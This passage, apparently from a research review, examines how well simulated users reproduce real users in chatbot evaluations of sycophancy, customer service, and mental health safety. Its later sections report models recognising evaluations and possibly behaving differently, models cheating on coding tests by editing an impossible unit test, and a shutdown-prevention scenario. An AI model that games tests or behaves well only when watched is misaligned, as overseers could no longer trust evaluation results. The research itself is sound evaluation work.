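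The feedback loop between real users and the model was also weak. If a model's reply scored one point higher, the user's next message would score 0.057 higher, which would add only 0.057 × 0.151 = 0.009 points to the model's following reply. The same one-point increase would add 0.39 points directly. Over a few turns, most of the persistence comes from the model's own earlier replies, as Mehta and colleagues also found in the delusional conversations. The reversal under simulation is statistically clear, but it would matter more in conversations much longer than these.

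In a sycophancy test, an error in the average level of sycophancy can therefore hide an error in how the user and chatbot influence each other. The models' replies to simulated users were on average 0.41 points more sycophantic than their replies to people, so a test with these users might exaggerate the problem overall. But it would miss a model that becomes more flattering as the user does, because the simulated conversations show the opposite pattern. The simulated users did not reproduce people who start out reserved and gradually warm to a flattering chatbot.

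Simulated users' relationship-seeking hardly responded to the chatbot. A simulated user's score mainly followed its previous score, with a coefficient of 0.58, compared with 0.31 for people. This simulator would therefore be of little use for testing whether a chatbot encourages emotional attachment, because its simulated users show strong relationship-seeking whatever the chatbot does.

Even so, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did. Both put the model trained on each person's own preferences first, then the one trained on everyone's, then the original model, and last the one that received personal details in its prompt. But the simulated users predicted individual preferences poorly, picking the same favourite as the person they were playing in 32.3% of cases, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 68.8%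 of cases.

The correct overall ranking also depended on shuffling the order of the models in the prompt. Simulated users ranked the first model in their prompt highest 44.9% of the time and the last model highest only 7.2% of the time. Shuffling averaged out this bias, but a fixed order could easily have produced the wrong winner. The ranking covers only four models and reflects how much people liked them. Participants tended to rate sycophantic models higher, so a simulator that reproduces people's preferences may rank the models badly on safety.

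### Users who lose interest

Much of the research on simulated users compares them with paid participants who act out an assigned task and have little reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses people with their own money at stake. Chen collected 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. In 793 of them, the customer eventually paid.

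Chen cut 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and asked Claude to write the customer's next message. Chen then used another prompt to classify the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

| Customer's next message | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
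| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| About to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% | – | – |

Simulated customers tended to consider the service when real ones backed away, although the simulation did not produce extra sales. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?" The difference was greatest after the agent pitched the service, when 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering it. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who used these simulated customers to choose a sales tactic would overestimate how well pitching works.

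Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or curt. Before this change, the simulated messages were too interested by 0.40 steps for non-buyers and 0.09 steps for buyers, on a five-step scale from resisting to about to buy. With the new instruction, they were 0.10 steps too interested for non-buyers and 0.19 steps too reluctant for buyers. The errors for the two groups still differed by almost as much as before. Chen concludes that the instruction made the simulated users act less interested but didn't teach the simulator which users should be uninterested.

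But even a perfect simulator would leave some gap. If 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and 50 are about to refuse while the other 50 are about to ask the price, a simulator can do no better than refuse half the time. It will then seem too interested compared with the customers who refused and too reluctant compared with the others, which is the pattern the new instruction produced. In the full collection, 72% of customers did not buy, and with that mix the two errors average to only +0.02 steps. The instruction may therefore have worked better than the study suggests. This doesn't explain the original simulator's errors, since it was too interested compared with both groups.

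Despite its title, the study also doesn't measure customers leaving the conversation. Each comparison uses a point where the real customer wrote another message, so customers who stopped answering contribute only their earlier replies. A language model assigned all the labels. Parents who refuse politely on behalf of a child may also express reluctance differently from other chatbot users.

Huang provides a little evidence on when users leave a conversation. In a sample of 300 conversations that included people who never replied, real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna more often declined to reply after an endorsement. Counting silence as no pushback widened the stance gap to −0.17. *PRISM-X* provides no evidence on leaving because its simulated conversations were set to the same number of turns as the human ones.

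*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* checks whether a simulator stops where the real user did. To test for sycophancy, evaluators also need to know whether the chance of leaving changes with the chatbot's behaviour. They could measure this by calculating a stance gap for departures instead of pushback.

If people leave when a chatbot corrects them and stay when it flatters them, a sycophantic chatbot will have longer conversations and so more chances to do harm. An evaluation whose simulated users stay for 25 turns whatever the chatbot writes doesn't measure this part of the risk, because honest and sycophantic chatbots get equally long conversations.

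## Whether an unrealistic simulated user changes the result

An unrealistic simulated user can distort a test by leading the conversation somewhere a real user wouldn't, which makes the test easier, harder or different for the target model. It can also make the test recognizable to the target model, which may then behave better than it would in real use. In the studies so far, success rates and some failure rates changed a lot with the choice of simulated user, but rankings of models mostly stayed the same.

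### An easier customer

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of real and simulated users, using the customer service tasks in τ-bench. The chatbot might have to change a flight booking or process a return while following company rules, and it succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer, but they asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations for each task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the chatbot in every conversation.

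The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 77.8% with the most favourable simulated customer. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to role-play or imitate people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions. One of the four, UserLM, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

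Simulated customers were more polite than people and blamed the chatbot less. GPT-4o used words like "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the chatbot was looking at the wrong flight booking, and the person twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the chatbot to add three bags to a booking that the chatbot had just identified as a different trip.

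GPT-4o also changed its approach more often than people did, in 19.1% of messages compared with 8.4%, for example by offering an email address when a name didn't work. Other simulators did this less often than people. In a smaller set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed its approach in 8% of messages, compared with 12% for people.

It is less clear that these differences in manner caused the differences in success. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured the gap in success rates between people and a simulator in each group, and averaged the sizes of the gaps to get what they call the calibration error. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 40% of hard tasks with people and 50% with a simulator, and on 90% of easy tasks with people and 80% with the simulator. If half the tasks are hard, both averages are 65%, but the calibration error is 10 percentage points.

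A simulated user can communicate very differently from people and still produce roughly the right success rates. GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people in communication style, while groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. But its calibration error was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people doing the same tasks. Reacting much as people do doesn't guarantee accurate success rates either. GPT-5.1 came much closer to people in how it reacted to problems, scoring 88.1 out of 100, but its calibration error was 17.2 points.

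Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic with a new prompt, instructing the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The table shows the results on the 50 tasks.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
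| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change tack | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |

The new prompt made the simulated customers less polite and slower to volunteer information, as intended. But they became twice as uncertain as people, and showed less emotion despite the instruction to get frustrated. Their overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the success rates moved further from those with people. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might work. But the result shows that an evaluator who corrects a few visible faults needs to check the success rates again.

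Even with a perfect simulated customer, τ-bench would still score the conversations, and its scores often differed from people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. Replacing people's judgments with a model's would introduce another error, because GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use the chatbot again.

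The study used one main chatbot, so it shows that simulators can give the wrong success rate, but not that they would rank several chatbots incorrectly. The human participants were also role-playing, and the researchers discarded conversations that a judge model rated as poor role-play or careless. If that removed some of the least patient participants, real customers may differ from simulated ones even more than the remaining participants did.

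### Errors that an average can hide

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the retail tasks from τ-bench to find out where simulated customers go wrong. They first kept GPT-4o as the chatbot and changed only the model playing the customer. The chatbot's success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model might be better at playing the customer, or it might have seen the tasks during training.

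They then chose 18 tasks for people to attempt. GPT-4o had already played both the chatbot and the customer five times on each task, and the researchers picked three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which seems close.

The simulation underestimated the chatbot's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, so the averages understate the errors. On tasks that had always failed in simulation, the chatbot succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Across all six levels of simulated success, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

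Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A chatbot with a true success rate of 20% on a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks may just have been unlucky. Luck in choosing tasks is a poor explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because repeating those tasks in simulation should tend to move their success rate up towards the benchmark's average of about 68%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

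The errors also depended on who was using the chatbot. Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The chatbot succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The average errors were 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The difference was larger among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but that comparison included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

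Both groups attempted tasks from the same set, so any luck in choosing the tasks affected them equally. The simulated success rate was 50% for everyone, which was almost exactly right for one group and more than 10 percentage points too high for the other. A developer who checked the simulator only against the group it matched would have no reason to suspect a problem. The chatbot's actual success rates did not differ significantly among young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, but the simulation was less accurate for the Indian participants than for speakers of Standard American English.

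### Rankings that agreed with people's

*SimulatorArena* provides the best evidence that simulated users can still be useful for comparing chatbots. It collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from nine chatbots with maths problems or writing documents, and rated the chatbots from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in the same tasks, and a language model rated the chatbots from the simulated conversations.

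The researchers divided the maths conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of chatbot and difficulty level, and grouped the document conversations by chatbot and document type. They then ranked the groups by human ratings and by simulated ratings, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With only the task and some background, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Detailed user profiles raised these to 0.77 and 0.70.

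In maths, the most useful details described how users interacted, such as how long their messages were, whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. This fits the argument that a simulated user's reactions matter more than its style. Simulation also cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

These correlations may overstate how well simulators rank chatbots. Real and simulated users might both give every chatbot lower ratings on a hard maths problem. The two sets of ratings would then correlate across groups even if the simulated users couldn't tell a good tutor from a poor one. In the writing task, people rated most of the chatbots similarly and only the small Phi-3 models stood out, so part of the agreement may come from simulators recognising the weakest models.

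The profiles also came from the real conversations that the simulations had to match. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract details from each conversation, such as which mathematical concepts the person understood and which they struggled with. A developer testing a new chatbot would have to reuse old profiles or invent new ones, and either might work less well. The researchers reused the profiles to test 18 chatbots, and GPT-5 came first in both tasks. However, the human ratings covered only nine older models.

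People don't agree perfectly with each other either. When two people used the same chatbot for the same maths problem, their ratings differed by more than one point in 55.9% of cases. For documents on the same topic, the figure was 41.9%. A simulator therefore can't be expected to predict every individual rating, and averages are a fairer test. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users ranked four models in the same order as people did, which also supports using simulation for broad comparisons of which chatbots people like.

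### One benchmark with three simulated users

Ratings and customer service tasks don't measure safety. *FIGS* comes closer because it tests for sycophancy in conversations with five user messages. It also measures Calibrated Validation (CV), which is whether a chatbot responds properly to what users reveal about their feelings, circumstances and choices.

In one of their examples, a user is frustrated because a colleague missed a deadline, suspects that it was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. A chatbot that agrees with this suspicion without evidence is being sycophantic. If the chatbot explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent but ignores the user's frustration, it passes on sycophancy and fails on CV. It would also fail on CV if it called the user "traumatized", which the user never claimed to be, or insisted on sending the complaint after the user decided against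 it.

The researchers tested three target models with three different models playing the user. They ran 100 sycophancy scenarios and 100 CV scenarios for each combination. The table shows how often the target models failed.

| Target model and measure | User: DeepSeek V4 Flash | User: Gemma 4 26B | User: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
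| GLM 5.3, sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, CV | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, CV | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3, CV | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Sycophancy rates hardly depended on which model played the user. The small increases for Gemini and GLM could be due to chance, since each rate has a margin of error of about ±10 points. CV failures rose by more than 20 points for all three targets when GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three user models, replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash as the user.

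To find out why, the researchers examined 28 scenarios in which the DeepSeek target passed with the weaker simulated user and failed with the stronger one. The weaker user tended to ask analytical questions, which a chatbot could answer well without much warmth. The stronger user mentioned painful feelings repeatedly, so a detached reply became a more obvious failure each time. It also raised the personal stakes, for instance by including an accusation of malice in a factual question.

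The sycophancy rates may have stayed steady largely because of the benchmark's design. Every simulated user followed the same written plans, which set out the arguments and pressure for each message. These plans may have supplied most of what makes a chatbot give in, so that changing the user model had little effect. Simulated users who improvise might produce more varied results, as Tang and colleagues found when they compared fixed lines with users who chose their own tactics.

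The pressure in the plan also made little difference. On average across eight target models, the sycophancy rate was 46.5% in scenarios with low stakes and a user who accepts correction, and 48.6% in scenarios with high stakes and a user who presses repeatedly. However, the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight targets, failed only one of them, they kept that one. This could have made the low-pressure scenarios unusually difficult, so the small difference may not mean that evaluators can ignore how persistent real users are.

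The two measures differed in system prompt as well as subject. The target models had an ordinary system prompt in the sycophancy scenarios, while the one in the CV scenarios told them to prioritise accuracy and limited how much they could say about feelings. That prompt may have made them especially vulnerable to a user who kept bringing feelings up. With the ordinary prompt, CV failures might have depended less on the simulated user.

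For some models, the choice of simulated user seems to matter more than the prompt change the researchers were studying. With the weakest simulated user, the accuracy prompt raised DeepSeek's CV failures from 5.5% to 10.0%, not a significant difference, so the prompt seemed to do little harm. With the same prompt and the strongest simulated user, DeepSeek failed 42% of the time. The researchers didn't test the strongest user with the ordinary prompt, so it is unclear how much of that 42% was due to the accuracy prompt.

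On each measure, the three target models ranked in the same order with every simulated user. Gemini was the most sycophantic, followed by GLM and then DeepSeek. Gemini also had the most CV failures, followed by DeepSeek and then GLM. But how often Gemini failed on either measure varied greatly with the simulated user.

Verdicts on individual conversations were much less reliable than the averages. When the researchers ran each scenario three times with the same simulated user, only 49% to 62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict every time, depending on the target. A language model that compared the transcripts attributed 69% of the differences mainly to the simulated user. The changes in verdict largely cancelled out, so each target's overall sycophancy rate varied by only three to five points. One transcript can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not whether it would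 happen again.

### Agreement among simulators

Three simulated users that produce the same sycophancy rate might all be wrong in the same way. For example, if two simulators give a chatbot success rates of 75% and 77%, but its rate with people is 64%, both are more than 10 points too high. Most of Zhou and colleagues' general-purpose simulators did err in the same direction. Many language models learned from similar text and were trained in similar ways to be helpful assistants, so they may share habits that people lack.

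Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement. If changing the user model moves a failure rate from 17% to 42%, at least one simulator must be producing a rate far from what real users would produce. The comparison can't show which one is closer. GPT-6 Astra exposes more CV failures in *FIGS*, but real users might repeat their feelings less often than it does. Zhou and colleagues note that agreement across simulators can show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but that a claim about real users still needs to be checked with people.

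### When the target model notices the test

Even a simulated user who says what a real person would say can distort the result if the target model recognises the conversation as a test. Suppose two models would each fail in 10% of real conversations but in only 2% of those they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 80% of tests and the second 20%, their failure rates in the evaluation will be 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%) and 8.4%. The first model would look more than twice as safe only because it recognises more tests.

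Researchers can look for comments such as "this seems like a test" in a model's reasoning, but a model might notice a test without mentioning it. They can also ask a judge model to rate how realistic a transcript looks, but judges sometimes confidently classify real conversations as tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, prefer the realism win rate. A judge model sees pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and has to decide which is real. The realism win rate is the percentage of pairs in which it chooses the test. A rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing.

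The score depends on which real transcripts the researchers use. If the test involves a suicidal user and the real conversations are about fixing software, the judge can identify the test from its subject alone. Using real conversations about distressing subjects helps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake even real harmful requests for tests when it compared them with ordinary requests. A test about something harmful may therefore look suspicious however well the simulated user writes.

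### More realistic messages, but not more realistic conversations

Researchers have used Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user and looks for failures, to test whether more realistic user messages make a test harder to recognise. In one experiment, they gave the auditor a tool that wrote messages in the style of real users. The tool was a language model without the usual training as an assistant, which imitated examples from WildChat. The researchers ran five sycophancy scenarios ten times each and compared the resulting conversations with real ones in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation.

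The tool raised the realism win rate for the first message from 23% to 47%, so a judge could barely tell it from a real one. But the complete conversations were no harder to tell from real ones than before. The judge's explanations suggest that other signs gave them away. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts without the tool and only 7% with it, but it still pointed out that the subject seemed chosen to test a chatbot's response to harm and that the conversation developed too neatly. Someone in a real mental health crisis is unlikely to reveal a little more in each message, in a sensible order, with the most serious problem last.

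The judge also flagged real conversations as suspicious because of their harmful subjects, but almost never because they developed too neatly. Neat development is therefore the better thing to fix in simulated conversations, since evaluators still have to test harmful subjects. The GPT-4 dialogues that D'Costa and colleagues studied had a similar problem, in that each line could sound natural while the exchange as a whole was too orderly. Checking messages one at a time would miss both problems.

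### More realistic coding tests with the same failure rate

Kissane and colleagues had more success with tests of coding assistants. Petri's auditor normally invents the software project, system prompt and tools, and often makes them suspiciously tidy. When the researchers gave it real ones to copy or adapt, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% across 50 tests.

In these evaluations, the user asked the target to fix a bug without changing the program's automated tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The target failed if it changed that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was not significantly different in the more realistic conversations. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed slightly more often in them, but the margin of error was large.

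This is some evidence that recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. But a judge could still identify even the more realistic tests as tests about two-thirds of the time. As Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, raising the realism win rate from 5% to 33% wouldn't be enough to reveal a change in behaviour that occurs only when a model is almost certain that a conversation is real. Cheating on a coding test may also depend less on the user than flattery does.

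Real software didn't help much when the scenario was implausible. In a test of whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, the realism win rate stayed near 0% even with real software. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real software raised it only to 19.3%.

### Letting the target criticise the test

A newer method, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's messages before the test continues. The auditor drafts a message, the target model comments on how realistic it is, and the auditor rewrites it. The target model then chooses the more realistic version. The auditor can repeat these steps or develop several versions at once, which takes more computation but makes the test harder to recognise.

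On Petri's existing scenarios, the method roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though the rate stayed below 50%. The models also commented on being in a test about half as much. The two Claude models behaved slightly worse overall and became more sycophantic, while GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better.

Critique refinement made the test less recognisable, but it also made the user's pressure less obvious, more gradual and more detailed. The researchers think these changes to the conversations made the Claude models more likely to give in, and that the scenarios for GPT-5.5 became less harmful. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the Claude models had been behaving well because they recognised the test. To find out, researchers would need to change how suspicious the model is while keeping the user's messages the same.

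Making conversations more realistic can also mean finding fewer failures. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing power to try more versions of each conversation, they found more concerning behaviour than with critique refinement, but the conversations were less realistic. Trying more versions may suit someone looking for an example of a failure, but checking whether good behaviour is genuine requires the more realistic conversations from critique refinement.

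### How often the newest models suspect a test

Recent models suspect they are being tested too often for evaluators to treat this as a rare complication. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't show how often the model was convinced it was being tested, or how often it behaved differently as a result.

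Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, at 43% of automated audits, because it counts only those in which evidence from inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a particular choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

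The 96% figure also makes the effect harder to study. Researchers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, but with Mythos 5.2 they would have very few conversations without that suspicion. Those few would probably also be the most ordinary ones, with fewer chances to misbehave.

### Which results depended on the simulator

Absolute rates depended most on the simulated user. The chatbot's success in customer service and the target models' CV failures both changed by more than 10 points, enough to change a decision about whether to release a model. Differences between groups of users were also unreliable, because a simulation that suited one group gave much too optimistic results for another.

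Rankings held up better, but the evidence is limited. *SimulatorArena* and *PRISM-X* compared simulated users with people but measured how much people liked a chatbot. *FIGS* measured sycophancy but compared simulated users only with each other, and its three target models had fairly different failure rates. None of these studies shows that simulated users can correctly rank two similar models on safety.

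The results changed most when the target model depended on the user for something that simulators handled differently. A customer service chatbot has to get information from the customer, and a simulated customer may provide it too readily. A test of how a chatbot responds to feelings depends on how much the user reveals. In the *FIGS* sycophancy scenarios, the written plan already supplied the false claim and the pressure, so the simulator had less to get wrong. That makes the sycophancy rates more repeatable, but if the plan called for more pressure than real people apply, the rates would be too high with all three simulators.

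Making tests harder to recognise did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks, but two later Claude models became more sycophantic when both the realism and the pressure changed. We cannot extend either result to Mythos 5.2, which suspected it was being tested far more often than not.

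## What safety evaluations have checked, and what they should check

Researchers usually validate the simulated users in a safety evaluation by asking experts whether the simulated messages or conversations seem realistic. Experts can catch unnatural wording this way, but their ratings don't show whether simulated users calm down, object or leave when real people would. Testing that requires comparing simulated users with real people in the same situations, which none of the checks below did.

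### How published evaluations checked their users

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) described the test's first version and an early check of its simulated users. SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer and colleagues built with Petri, combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking permission for a risky act. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI therapists on simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond less safely to a distressed user who also has a delusion.

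Three other evaluations are not specifically about mental illness. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten chatbots for 809 helpful or harmful behaviours, such as doing a student's work instead of teaching. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested whether chatbots could calm angry users by acknowledging their feelings and avoiding blame. *SPINE* (Tang and colleagues) measures sycophancy towards a user who keeps defending a false belief.

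| Evaluation | Basis for the simulated users | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, first version | Clinicians' descriptions of ten users | 15 clinicians rated realism | 4.1 out of 5 |
| SIM-VAIL | 30 pairs of a vulnerability and an aim | 27 doctors rated single messages | 4.15 out of 5 |
| Steenstra and colleagues | Types of drinker from a national survey | Nine professionals and students rated whole sessions | 3.77 out of 5 |
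| ImpactBench | Scenarios from a language model | Ten internal experts rated 86 conversations | 3.07 out of 4 |
| *Lost in Delusion* | 40 documented cases | Two raters labelled distress and delusion | Agreement of 0.81 and 0.57 |
| Sun and colleagues | One prompt for three different models | None | – |
| *SPINE* | One prompt for a persistent user | None for the user | – |

The first four evaluations in the table used plausibility ratings. *Lost in Delusion* used real cases to invent its simulated users. Aquilina and colleagues collected news reports, court documents and people's own accounts of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined details from these into 30 fictional people, whom a co-author with clinical training reviewed. Two raters then checked whether the simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions. Corrected for chance, their agreement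 with the intended labels was good for distress and moderate for delusions, which shows that the model mostly followed its instructions. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the messages are stylised compared with real chat logs.

Expert ratings depend on what the experts know and what they see. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study saw one user message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge how a user changed over a conversation. Only ten gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. The clinicians who rated VERA-MH treat patients, but Belli and colleagues point out that people are often more direct with chatbots than with therapists. The researchers had also changed an earlier version of the simulated users because it seemed too direct. A clinician might prefer a hesitant simulated user who sounds like a patient in a consulting room, even if real chatbot users are more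 direct.

Evaluators' written and spoken comments can be more useful than their scores. In the alcohol study, one evaluator compared a patient's lines to "a dramatic Disney movie", and another described the patient and the AI therapist as stuck in an argument made of metaphors. The evaluators scored the patient lowest, at 3.47 out of 5, on whether it could pass for a real one. They also saw the patient's description and simulated thoughts, so they were partly judging whether the dialogue matched the description.

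Steenstra and colleagues also had the simulated patients complete clinical questionnaires. The answers matched their assigned traits, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the model had been given those traits, so this only shows that it could express them in a questionnaire. Real patients with the same level of hopelessness might answer and talk quite differently.

Other evaluations could copy the way ImpactBench chose its simulated user. Before the main test, five experts rated six models playing users in ten scenarios, without knowing which model was which. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5, which scored highest for realism. A blind comparison is better than picking a model by habit, but the best of six candidates may still behave unlike a person. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the ten chatbots in the test, so a tenth of the conversations were between two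 copies of the same model.

### What a realism rating can miss

A rater reads a conversation and decides whether it could have happened. To judge a simulated user's reactions, an evaluator also needs to know what the user would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

In *Lost in Delusion*, the simulated user's distress follows a fixed schedule, whatever the chatbot writes. In one version, the user sends four calm messages, then four mildly distressed ones, four moderately distressed ones, and four that also mention self-harm, suicide or harming others. Each transcript can be believable, because a person in crisis might well get worse after a sensible reply. But no chatbot can calm this user down, so the test can't show which chatbot would be best at it.

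The schedule suits the researchers' own question better. They ran each fictional user with and without the delusion, so the chatbots faced similar distress in both versions. This comparison can support a claim about the effect of delusional language even if real distress doesn't develop in four stages. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users towards help in 37.2% of its replies without the delusion and 8.3% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rarely endorsed the delusions.

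The way a user reacts can change whether a chatbot fails. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first seriously concerning reply in each of several hundred conversations and replaced the user message before it with a calmer one. They generated new replies to both the original and the calmer messages, and the replies to the calmer ones were much less concerning. A simulated user that stays agitated when a real one would settle down could therefore produce failures the real user would never see.

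Realism ratings also can't show whether simulated users behave in a certain way more often than real users do. The ImpactBench experts rated 81.4% of the sampled conversations somewhat or very realistic, and said that the user applied significant or extreme pressure in 70.9%. But each conversation could seem realistic even if real users applied that much pressure less often.

Sun and colleagues' study shows how much these choices can matter. To simulate users with low, medium and high resistance to calming down, they used three different models with the same prompt. For chatbots with an ordinary prompt, the table shows how often the simulated user was more hostile at the end of a five-turn conversation than at the start.

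| Chatbot | Low resistance | Medium resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 26.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.6% | 34.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 18.4% | 83.8% |

Mistral escalated conflicts least often with the medium-resistance user and most often with the high-resistance one. In *FIGS*, by contrast, three chatbots ranked in the same order with every simulated user. Evaluators can't assume that a ranking will stay the same when the simulator changes, and without human data they can't tell which of the three users Mistral faced is most like a person. The models playing those users also differ in size and developer, so the differences in "resistance" could arise simply because the smallest model loses track of its complaint.

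Instructions to acknowledge feelings and avoid blame did reduce escalation for all nine pairs of chatbot and user, although some of the improvements were tiny. For Mistral with the medium-resistance user, the rate fell only from 18.4% to 17.6%. The study gives a developer some reason to try those instructions, but little help in choosing between the chatbots.

### Human and automated red-teaming

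Red-teamers don't have to resemble average users, but a developer might want to replace human testers with automated ones, so it matters whether both find the same failures.

The evidence suggests that simulated users and people playing users expose some of the same chatbot failures. *SimAI* tested three chatbots in long conversations with simulated psychiatric patients. The chatbots gave inappropriate advice, misrepresented their own abilities and agreed too much with harmful reasoning. *SimAI* reports that an earlier study, in which psychologists played vulnerable users, found similar failures. But *SimAI* used that study's scoring system, so it was partly looking for the same failures, and the comparison can't show what either method missed.

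Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that human testers can adapt as a conversation develops, but that their testing is slow, hard to standardise and tends to reuse familiar approaches. Automated testers can cover many more combinations of user and situation. Each method therefore probably finds some failures that the other misses, but the researchers did not try both on the same chatbots.

A fair comparison would give human and automated testers the same chatbots and a similar budget, then count the distinct kinds of failure each group finds. Suppose people find 30 kinds, automated testers find 40, and 20 of those kinds are the same. An evaluation that used only automated testers would find more kinds than one that used only people, but it would miss ten that people found.

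Agreement between simulated users and human red-teamers wouldn't prove that either group behaves like normal users. The humans are also playing a part, and Steenstra and colleagues note that a chatbot's bad advice doesn't really affect red-teamers.

### Attempts to build better simulators

Training a model on people's messages is the most obvious way to make it write like a person. UserLM, which was trained on real chats, writes more like a person than models prompted to role-play, but it struggles to follow detailed instructions. That could be a serious problem in safety testing, where the simulated user often needs a particular belief, history and level of risk. Ordinary chat logs also contain few crises. HumanLM, another trained simulator, represents the user's internal state as well as the user's words.

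*SimAI* also represents how parts of that state affect each other. For example, anxiety might make a patient avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and then anxiety. The simulator stores these relationships as a network of situations, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations. One model, the Observer, builds the network from a description of the patient. Another, the Actor, uses the network to write the patient's messages. Some links are hidden at first and may emerge during the conversation.

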